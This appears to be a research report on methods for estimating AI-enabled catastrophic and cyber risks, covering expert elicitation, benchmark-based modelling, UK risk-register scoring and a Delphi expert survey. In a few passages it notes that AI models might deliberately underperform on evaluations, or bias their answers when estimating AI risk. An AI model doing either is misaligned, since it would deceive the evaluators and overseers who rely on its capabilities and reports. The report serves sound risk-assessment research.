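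Even realistic exercises give limited information if a company holds only a few. Suppose it runs 20 and contains the problem every time. A true failure rate of one in seven would still produce that record about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that containment fails less than one time in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 successful exercises in a row. Testing three barriers separately and multiplying their failure rates would take far fewer exercises, but it would miss events that disable all three at once, such as a power cut.

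## Estimating impact when there are no past cases

An exercise can test whether a company would contain an attack, but not how many people the attack would harm if containment failed. Assessors would normally estimate that from past attacks, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. Researchers have proposed two methods for estimating the harm. Both break a possible disaster into steps, because people may know something about each step even if nobody has seen the whole sequence. In one method, specialists give a number and a range for each step, while the other uses broad bands for likelihood and severity.

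### Six steps from scenario to estimate

Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, describe the quantitative method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They developed it on cyberattacks, measuring harm in dollars of economic damage per year.

**1. Choosing scenarios.** A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The team's lists allow 560 combinations, far too many to model. The team drops unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and mostly keeps attacks that have been common in the past.

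**2. Split each scenario into risk factors.** The basic formula has four:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The expected harm is 100 × 10 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 million a year.

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of each step. In the team's model of a ransomware attack on a small company, the attacker has a 50% chance of running malicious code on the victim's machines, then a 70% chance of gaining administrator privileges, then a 90% chance of collecting the files. The chance of completing all three steps is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 31.5%. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, but a model that lists the routes an attacker could take will miss some. An expert who judges whether a foreign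 government could get into a network can allow for every route, including ones nobody has written down.

**3. Estimate the baseline.** The baseline is the harm that attackers would do without useful help from AI. The team estimates it from crime statistics and case histories, and a specialist reviews the numbers. To test the review, the team replaced three of the twelve probabilities in one model with false ones, for example changing the probability for collecting files from 90% to 25%. The reviewer objected to all three, though he said only that one of them seemed a little high. But the test involved only one reviewer, and the team had warned him that some values might be false.

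**4. The team chooses indicators of what AI can do.** It uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI models. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real security flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Uplift studies would be better evidence, but they are expensive and their results apply only to the model tested, whereas anyone can rerun a benchmark on the next model.

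**5. Experts estimate how the indicators change the factors.** For each factor, the experts consider about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate how likely attackers would be to complete this step if the task were the hardest their AI model could reliably solve. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier pilot study of this approach in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their example, an expert learns that a model can solve a task called "Unbreakable" and raises their estimate of the chance of creating working malware by 5%.

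**6. Combine the answers by simulation.** A computer draws a value for every factor from the experts' ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The team can then use the distribution of results to find the average harm or the chance of exceeding a given loss.

### How the experts' answers become a range

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from specialists. Murray and colleagues use a version called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers for every question: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. Asking for the extremes before the best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then meet to discuss their reasons, and each makes a second set of estimates alone, without having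 to agree with the others.

The simulation preserves disagreement between experts by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time. Suppose one expert expects 10 successful attacks a year costing $1 million each, and another expects 100 costing $5 million each. Their totals are $10 million and $500 million, which average $255 million. Averaging each factor first would give 55 attacks at $3 million each, or $165 million. That figure is lower, and it hides that one expert's total is 50 times the other's.

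The procedure is slow. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For a single model, each expert had to give 50 estimates, all with ranges and written reasons. One model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

The quality of the ranges also varied. An expert whose estimates are far from the rest of the group's has some reason to be less sure and to give a wider range. But the correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. Another expert gave a value for one factor that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

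### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios. The nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against a small company. To cover all nine scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

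The table compares the estimated harm with AI at the level of October 2025 to the baseline. Attackers range from level 1, amateurs, to level 5, the most capable governments.

| Attack | Attacker level | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and fraudulent business emails | 1 | Higher, with the largest rise |
| Data theft using bought passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Theft of network access | 2 | Higher |
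| Flooding a service with traffic | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small company | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against a large company | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

The team's estimates were significantly higher again for an AI model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. The 2025 level is already out of date, because OpenAI rated its newer Astra model "Critical" for cyber capability in September 2026.

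The team included only scenarios where it expected AI to help, so a rise in seven of the nine does not show that AI helps with most kinds of attack. The phishing result is also less certain than its top ranking suggests, because neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people. The estimate depends on a judgement about what a model's performance on hacking tasks implies about its ability to write phishing emails.

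The two falls are probably in part a product of the method. The simulated experts thought AI could slow down skilled attackers by making mistakes. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the best guess goes up. For quantities such as damage, the team uses a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

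Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $30 million. The average is (1 + 4 × 2 + 30) ÷ 6 = $6.5 million. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely damage to $3 million, with a range of $2–5 million, the average falls to (2 + 4 × 3 + 5) ÷ 6 ≈ $3.2 million. In the model, AI would then roughly halve the damage, even though the expert thought AI made a typical attack worse.

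To find out how AI adds to the harm, the team divides the change among the four factors. Suppose that in the earlier example AI raises the number of groups by 20%, attempts per group by 20%, the chance of success by 50% and the damage by 25%. The expected harm rises from $10 million to $27 million (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.25 = 2.7 times). Since the factors multiply, the team compares their logarithms, which add up. On that measure, the higher chance of success accounts for about 41% of the change and the greater damage for about 22%.

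No factor dominated across the nine models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, because the simulated experts thought the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back. Catastrophic risk also depends on whether AI lets attackers move on to bigger victims. For ransomware, the models showed no clear shift of this kind. For infrastructure, they showed AI drawing relatively more attackers to large sites, but successful attacks rose less there than at small ones.

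On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the humans expected AI to increase total harm far more than the simulated experts did, in places by over ten times as much. The two groups' probabilities were similar, about 6% apart on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, were up to 70% lower. The humans also disagreed most among themselves about quantities, since damage, unlike probability, has no upper limit. The choice of expert therefore matters most when estimating impact, and eight of the nine results depend on the simulated experts, who gave the lower numbers.

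### Broad bands instead of single numbers

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the method used for nuclear reactors, to AI. They argue that an assessor without failure records cannot justify a precise probability but can reason about orders of magnitude, such as whether a chance is nearer 1% or 10%. The assessor rates each risk's severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and its likelihood, on a scale with defined odds. A ten-level risk matrix combines the two ratings, and a workbook collects the results for all the risks in a report card.

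Assessors look for risks by starting from the properties of the AI system instead of a list of familiar disasters. The framework sorts these properties, or "aspects", into capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what the system has access to) and impact domains (the parts of society it could affect) (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). For each aspect, assessors consider the harm the system could do by being good at something and by being bad at it.

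For example, an assessor might consider a hypothetical AI agent that can find security flaws, knows how hospitals prescribe drugs and has internet access. Working forwards from these properties, the assessor might find that a criminal could use the agent to break into a dosing system shared by several hospitals and change the doses. Some patients would die of overdoses, and others would miss treatment after the hospitals switched the system off. The assessor then works backwards from the overdoses to look for other causes, and might notice that an agent used by the hospitals could change the doses by mistake. An assessor who began with "cyberattack" would have missed this pathway because it involves no criminal.

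For the likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a formula that Murray and colleagues quote:

chance of harm = chance the capability exists × chance someone misuses it, if it exists × chance of harm, if someone misuses it

If the assessor puts the first at 10–100% and the other two at 1–10% each, the chance of harm is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. Each band covers a factor of ten, so the product covers a factor of 1,000. The three true values are unlikely to all be at the same end of their bands, so a chance near the middle, about 1 in 3,000, is more plausible than either extreme. If the overdoses would kill between 10 and 100 people, the expected loss is between 0.0001 deaths and one death. With an estimate this wide, the assessor can distinguish the hospital attack from a risk that might kill millions, but not from most risks of a similar size. The hospitals' own mistake would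 need a different formula because it doesn't involve misuse.

Bands can hide disagreement or exaggerate it. Two experts who expect 12 and 80 deaths would choose the same band, while two who expect 95 and 105 would choose different ones. Wisakanto and colleagues address this by having the assessor document the assumptions and reasoning used to reconcile evidence from theory, tests and other assessments into one level of risk. A reader can then challenge a particular assumption. The six-step method collects written reasons too, but its simulation also preserves the size of the disagreement.

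### Checking an estimate

Murray and colleagues point out that people can see when a numerical prediction is wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply damage by ten, and yearly losses hardly change, the model needs a review. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

Yearly losses are a good check on a prediction only if the crime is common and the predicted change is large. If ransomware costs small companies $1 billion a year, give or take 30%, a rise to $10 billion would be unmistakable, but a rise to $1.2 billion would look like an ordinary bad year. Losses could also stay flat because defences improved along with the attackers' AI. Criminals also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p used to encrypt its victims' files as well as stealing them, but now increasingly just steals them, so a model of the older attack no longer describes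 what the group does.

For rare disasters, loss data takes far too long to accumulate. Suppose AI raises the chance of a certain catastrophe from 2% to 20% a year. The chance of seeing none in ten years would be 82% at the old rate and 11% at the new one. Ten years without one would be fair evidence against the increase, but by then attackers would have gone through many generations of AI. Those ten years would also provide no information about how much harm the catastrophe would do.

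Researchers can use incident reports to check individual steps, such as how often attackers get past a particular defence. However, Jackson and colleagues note that databases of security flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part, and that estimates of damage vary widely between sources, as they did for NotPetya. The baseline of attacks made without AI is also disappearing, because there will be few new ones once most criminals use AI.

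Exercises avoid this problem because researchers can decide who gets the AI. The SaferAI team wants to publish its predictions before uplift studies are run and then compare them with the results. Suppose a model predicts that AI will raise novices' success at one step from 20% to 40%, and in a trial 10 of 50 people succeed without AI and 20 of 50 with it. The result matches the prediction exactly, but with so few people the true increase could be from about 2 to 38 percentage points. Such a trial could expose a badly wrong estimate of one step, but it could not check the damage at the end of the sequence, since nobody can ethically run that part.

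### Missing scenarios

Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing an AI system to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running, because an AI system may fail in ways that nobody has listed. They propose searching systematically through the AI system's properties and leaving a generous margin for what the search misses. They do not claim that the search can be complete, and Murray and colleagues think it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

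Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours attacks that resemble past ones. They argue that this is acceptable because they are looking only 12 months ahead, when entirely new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the total. That argument is reasonable for everyday cybercrime but much less reassuring for catastrophes, because an attack unlike any before it might be the one defenders are least able to contain.

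Several participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues suggested treating estimates of this kind as lower bounds. If the nine scenarios together exceeded a regulator's limit, that would be enough to show that the risk is too high, because including more scenarios could only raise the total. But if they fell below the limit, the regulator would not know whether the total risk did too.

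A model can include a scenario and still leave out how people would react to it. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the project on the forum LessWrong, objected that attacks would become far more common if they were very profitable, and that defenders would then respond to large losses by improving their defences. The model misses both effects because it estimates the number of attackers and their chance of success separately. Someone replying for the project agreed, but doubted that asking experts directly for the total harm would work better, because experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently and their answers about the total would depend much more on their private assumptions.

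### Rare extremes

A few extreme events can account for much of the average impact. Suppose that of 100,000 attacks, all but one cost $100,000, and the other spreads out of control and costs $10 billion. That one attack does half of all the damage and doubles the average to about $200,000. A specialist who had investigated 1,000 of these attacks would have a 1% chance of having seen the extreme one, and would probably estimate the average at $100,000.

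Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably underestimates risks of this kind. The ranges they collect reflect an expert's uncertainty about the average attack, not the variation between attacks. They recommend modelling the extremes separately.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2025) use past cases and a pilot survey of experts to estimate attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. They focus on programs that spread and destroy data, like NotPetya and the earlier WannaCry, which may account for much of the harm. They conclude that the main obstacle for attackers is finding "elite exploits", which work on widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and spread without anyone having to click on anything. Their estimates can draw on the history of worms, but there are no past cases of an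 AI system escaping human control and doing damage on that scale.

### Experts who are wrong together

Consulting more people reduces errors only if the errors are independent. Suppose nine experts are each typically wrong by a factor of three, some too high and some too low. Combining their estimates would reduce the typical error to a factor of about 1.4. But if all nine relied on a report that understated the damage by a factor of five, their combined estimate would also be five times too low, and their agreement would make it look reliable. Shuttle managers shared a similar error about how often the vehicle would fail.

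Simulated experts are especially exposed to this problem, because all five of the SaferAI team's were the same AI model with different instructions. They disagreed with one another less than the human experts did, which may only mean that they were less varied. When the team switched from one benchmark to the other, the simulated experts' estimates of AI's effect differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points, which is evidence that the estimates are consistent but not that they are accurate. Jackson and colleagues also consider it circular to use AI to estimate the risks of AI, since a more capable model might recognise what its answers were for and bias them.

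Murray and colleagues use the discussion round, experienced forecasters who question the experts' reasoning, and comparisons between groups to catch individual errors. They admit that these methods can't rule out an error that everyone shares. One possible shared error is outside the experts' control. If AI models can do more than the benchmarks show, because testers did not draw out their full abilities or because the models deliberately underperformed, every estimate based on those benchmarks will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to matter more than any other input in a large enough set of models.

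### Precise numbers from weak evidence

The three ransomware probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90% multiply to 31.5%. The team warned that the source material for each was weak, and gave ranges of 20–90%, 25–90% and 75–95%. Multiplying the lowest values gives a chance of about 4% and multiplying the highest gives about 77%, so 31.5% alone doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is.

Adding detail to a risk model does not necessarily improve its estimates. Workshop participants doubted that the available data could support very elaborate models, which may give a false sense of accuracy. The number of possible links between factors also grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five factors to 45 among ten, and most current models assume that the factors are independent. That is a poor assumption for AI, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

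Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the numbers so that other experts can identify which estimates they disagree with. This is difficult if an assessment only describes a risk as "high". *Quantitative AI risk assessment* compares the project to the *Reactor Safety Study*, whose first estimates were also imperfect.

The comparison is fair, but the reactor study's error bounds were much too narrow, and the AI estimates could have the same flaw. People will probably quote the AI estimates without any ranges, whatever the researchers advise. Bands make this harder, which is an advantage for a first assessment. A company deciding whether to buy a $5 million safeguard still needs an estimate more precise than a factor of 1,000. With the explicit ranges of the six-step method, the company can at least see which estimate to improve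 first.

### What the 2026 workshop left unresolved

The workshop brought together 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The resulting paper expresses doubts about current methods, and its co-authors include Murray and Wisakanto, who helped develop those methods.

Validation was one of the least developed areas. Engineers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues say that the participants did not settle which standard of validation would be both achievable and good enough to justify using a model, though they suggested several partial checks.

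One way to check a model without past cases is to vary each input and see how much the result changes. Suppose the number of attackers is between 80 and 120 and the damage per attack is between $20,000 and $2 million. The range for attackers can change the result by a factor of 1.5 and the range for damage by a factor of 100, so an error in the number of attackers matters much less. Another check is whether the same factors matter most when different experts supply the numbers. A model could pass both checks and still be wrong, because neither compares it with observations. Trials of individual steps do, so they are stronger evidence, but only about the steps they test.

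Workshop participants also favoured building several models with different assumptions. Two models might estimate the yearly damage at $50 million and $2 billion, but both predict that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another. That would be enough to choose between the safeguards, but not to decide whether the AI system was safe to release. The shared prediction would be weaker evidence if both models used the same benchmarks or the same experts. Participants did not settle how to combine models whose results diverge.

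The participants also disagreed on how often to update a model. Most thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, should trigger a revision, and that a fixed schedule alone would not be enough. This requires someone to keep a list of the assumptions behind each number and notice when one stops being true. Some participants wanted AI developers to build the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge them with independent information. They warned against letting an organisation that sells services to a developer audit that developer's model.

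## Combining the dimensions in one assessment

Suppose a government must choose which of two disasters to prepare for first. One is a blackout that would kill 30 people and cost £8 billion, and the other is a poisoning that would kill 2,000 people and cost £50 million. Its assessors have estimated each dimension in a different unit. They can report the figures side by side as a profile, rate each disaster by its worst score on any dimension, average the scores, or convert everything to money.

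The table applies all four rules to these two disasters and a pandemic. The figures are invented. The bracketed scores for deaths and cost follow bands that the British government published in 2025. The scores for essential services are assumptions.

| | Poisoning | Blackout | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2,000 (5) | 30 (2) | 200,000 (5) |
| Economic cost | £50 million (2) | £8 billion (4) | £300 billion (5) |
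| Essential services | Brief local disruption (1) | National failure (5) | Months of disruption (5) |
| Worst score | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average score | 2.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| Total at £2 million per death | £4 billion | £8.1 billion | £700 billion |
| Total at £10 million per death | £20 billion | £8.3 billion | £2.3 trillion |

The first three rows are the profile. The pandemic ranks worst because on every row it is worse than the poisoning and at least as bad as the blackout. The profile doesn't show whether the poisoning is worse than the blackout, and readers may decide that by whichever row they find most vivid. Profiles also get long, since scoring 95 risks on seven dimensions produces 665 scores.

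If each disaster is scored by its worst dimension, all three tie. Cutting the pandemic's death toll from 200,000 to 2,000 would not change its score. This rule stops a clean environment from offsetting thousands of deaths, and it doesn't give an event extra points for hitting several overlapping dimensions. But it depends heavily on the top level of each dimension being equally bad. If one dimension reaches 5 too easily, it decides most of the results.

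Averaging separates the three, but it puts the poisoning last. If deaths get 60% of the weight and the other two rows 20% each, the poisoning scores 3.6 and the blackout 3.0, which reverses their order. Equal weights also imply an odd trade-off between money and deaths. The blackout would gain one point on cost if its cost rose from £8 billion to £80 billion, and one point on deaths if its deaths rose from 30 to 100. In the average, an extra £72 billion therefore counts the same as 70 extra deaths, or about £1 billion per death. Adding dimensions on which an event scores low also reduces its average. An event that scores 5 on one of seven dimensions and 0 on the others averages 0.7.

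Converting the harms to money ranks the disasters and shows how far apart they are. Whether the blackout or the poisoning ranks as worse depends on the value assigned to a death, and the two are equal at about £4 million. The British government uses a little over £2 million, which makes the blackout worse, while the US Department of Transportation uses about £10 million, which makes the poisoning worse. The total also leaves out harms that nobody has priced, and counts a pound lost by a rich household the same as a pound lost by a poor one.

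In its *National Risk Profile Methodology*, Public Safety Canada recommends comparing rare large disasters with common medium-sized ones by average annualised loss, the expected financial loss per year. Like any expected loss, this figure doesn't show how bad the worst year could be.

### The UK National Risk Register

The British government combines dimensions of impact across a whole country's risks in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It covers 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

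For each risk, the responsible department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Departments then fill in a spreadsheet with the same impact criteria for every scenario, according to an internal method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). They estimate the chance of the scenario over the next two years for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, and over five years for the rest.

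Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international relations and the environment. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that assessors score each from 0 to 5 by the scope, scale and duration of the harm, then combine the scores into one. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these examples:

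| Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The UK government has changed how it combines the scores. In 2015, its *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* used the mean of five dimension scores. The 2026 guide describes overall impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions, which is closer to taking the worst score, though neither it nor the 2025 edition gives a formula. The difference matters for a disaster that is severe on only one dimension, because a 5 on that dimension and 0 on the other four would have averaged to 1 under the old rule.

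A score driven by one dimension can also change greatly when assessors learn more about that dimension. The register rated the impact of a water infrastructure failure as 1 (minor) in its 2025 edition and 5 (catastrophic) in its 2026 edition. The UK government attributes the increase to further analysis, which found much greater effects on essential services than it had expected. On the scale for economic cost, a rise of four levels is a factor of about 10,000. Britain's dependence on water can hardly have changed that much in a year, so either the old score must have been badly wrong or the scenario must have been very different. The register gives each risk a confidence rating and shows the uncertainty as lines on that risk's individual chart, but the matrix that compares all the risks shows only the scores.

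The top level, 5, has no upper limit, so a national power outage and a pandemic that makes half the population ill both score 5, as would any event with 1,001 deaths. The government also excludes highly unlikely extremes before scoring. This is sensible for decisions such as how many generators to buy, but for catastrophic AI risks the excluded extremes might account for most of the expected loss.

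The government still groups its most sensitive risks and plots each group at the average of its members' scores. According to the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* entry for electricity infrastructure, the full matrix shows this risk only as part of a group of cyberattacks on infrastructure. That group rates as moderate in the 2025 edition, while a failure of the national electricity transmission system rates as catastrophic.

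Averaging scores on a scale like this understates the average loss, because each level represents about ten times as much money as the one below. Suppose a group contains one attack that would cost £5 million and another that would cost £50 billion. Their scores of 1 and 5 average 3, which represents hundreds of millions of pounds, but the average loss is about £25 billion, which is level 5.

AI has no score of its own in the register. The government classes it as a "chronic" risk, one that causes harm gradually, and assesses such risks by a separate method. Departments that assess sudden events, such as cyberattacks, have to consider how AI might make those events worse.

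### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) scored AI risks on a severity scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. 214 of the experts completed all three.

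The 24 risks came from an MIT database that sorts 1,725 documented AI risks into categories. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The experts divided 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts.

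The levels covered ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. The table gives the definitions for four of them, from MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms |
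|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most brief, local disruption | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Moderate to significant local disruption | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million | Regional disruption to failure of critical services | Systematic voter suppression |
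| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Regional to national collapse | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Continental to global collapse | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the study asked experts to use the highest level any of those harms reached. It therefore used the worst score within each outcome and averaged across experts.

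The next table lists the five risks with the highest average severity. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or copy itself. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
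| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic mitigations, five were still above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None fell below 5%. Average severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points.

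The experts also judged who was exposed to the risks and who was responsible for reducing them, neither of which a single severity score shows. They rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### How to read the probabilities

The intervals are narrower than the uncertainty about the risks. The team calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the experts' answers and measuring how much the average varies. They indicate how much the result might change with a different set of similar experts. They don't give a range for the true probability or show how much the experts disagreed. If 80 experts put a risk at 5% and 20 put it at 80%, the average is 20%, though no expert gave that estimate. Saeri and colleagues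 report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

Average severity is even harder to interpret. A risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm scores 3, and so does one with a 50% chance each of negligible and catastrophic harm, although most people would treat the two very differently. In the results, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both average 3.49, but the experts thought dangerous capabilities were about five percentage points more likely to end in catastrophe.

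It would also be a mistake to combine the 24 probabilities, because the risks overlap and probably have causes in common. Someone who used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Eighteen risks that each had a 10% chance of catastrophe would give an 85% chance of at least one, but only if they were independent. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the probabilities and did not ask the experts for an overall one.

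The experts may have been too pessimistic. They were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. Research has found that specialists give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%, but some of them only counted events that killed far more people than the survey's threshold, 800 million in one case, so the comparison shows little about who is right.

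MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary of its own study, argues that most risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That is surely true if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but less clear if it is a $100 billion loss, perhaps through fraud spread over millions of victims. The study's results don't distinguish between the two.

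### Unequal levels and a missing band

Saeri and colleagues warn that the different definitions of a severity level may not be equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths, rather than more than one million. They also note that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, such as financial loss because it is easy to quantify. A 21% chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks therefore does not mean a 21% chance of a million deaths, since an expert who thought a million deaths almost impossible could still have given that answer because a $100 billion loss seemed likely.

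The lower levels also group harms of very different severity. Election interference is "minor" harm, on the same level as losing $10,000. An authoritarian takeover is "severe", along with a $100 million loss that a large company could absorb. Even the words and numbers within one cell can conflict. The cell for catastrophic financial loss lists both "economic collapse" and $100 billion, which is only about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year.

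The bands for financial loss and property damage also have a gap. "Severe" losses stop at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones start at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. The team originally started the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but a pilot test suggested this was too low because some AI-related harms, such as cybercrime, already exceed that every year. The team then raised the lower limit of the catastrophic level without raising the upper limit of the severe level.

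The NotPetya attack, with an estimated loss of more than $10 billion, would fall in the gap between "severe" and "catastrophic" or right at its edge. An expert who gave a similar or larger attack a 10% chance would have had to choose one of the two levels, and that choice would have determined whether those ten percentage points counted as "catastrophic". The researchers acknowledge that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% threshold.

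A better scale would close the gap, but experts would still have to decide whether a given loss belongs at the same level as a given number of deaths. The British scale has a smaller, opposite flaw in that its casualty bands overlap, so 17 casualties could score 1 or 2.

The list of harms also affects the result, because a harm that fits none of the categories will usually look small. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten areas covered harm to an AI system. The experts rated this risk low, and the researchers caution that the rating does not mean the experts thought it unimportant.

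### The price of a death

A severity scale that places a number of deaths and a financial loss at the same level implies a value per death, as California's legal threshold does. The table uses the lowest amounts in each level's bands.

| Scale or threshold | Deaths | Money | Implied value per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, severe | 100 casualties | $100 million | $1 million |
| Delphi study, catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
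| UK register, minor | 1 | £1 million | £1 million |
| UK register, catastrophic | About 1,000 | £10 billion | £10 million |
| California's law | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Metaculus question | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |

The last row comes from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that Saeri and colleagues cite when comparing their results with forecasts. The question implies a value 2,000 times the top level of their scale.

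The monetary value that the two graded scales imply for each death also changes in opposite directions as severity rises. On the British scale, it is ten times as high at the top as at the bottom, because the cost bands grow faster than the death bands. On the Delphi scale, it is a tenth as high at the catastrophic level as at the severe one. With the original $10 billion threshold, the implied value of a death would have been only $10,000. The fall on the Delphi scale is odd if a million deaths are at least a million times as bad as one.

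Government departments that put a price on preventing deaths use the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death, which is about the value the US Department of Transportation uses. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses $7.4 million in 2006 prices, or roughly $12 million after inflation. Australia uses about A$5.7 million (roughly US$4 million), and Britain uses around US$3 million for a road death.

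These values differ by a factor of about four. Much of the difference between the British and American values comes from how researchers estimate them. The British value goes back to surveys that asked people what they would pay for safety, while the American values are based mainly on how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs.

The Delphi study's $100,000 per death is far below all of these values. At the US transport value, a million deaths would be a loss of $13 trillion, 130 times the $100 billion on the same level, and $100 billion would correspond to about 7,700 deaths. A risk could therefore reach "catastrophic" much more easily through financial loss than through deaths, which may help explain why so many risks passed 10%.

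A law can apply to disasters above 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses without treating the two as equally bad, because the threshold only determines which disasters the law covers. Using the same severity levels for both harms causes problems when someone ranks events by level, averages the levels, or quotes the probability of reaching a level without saying which harm was involved.

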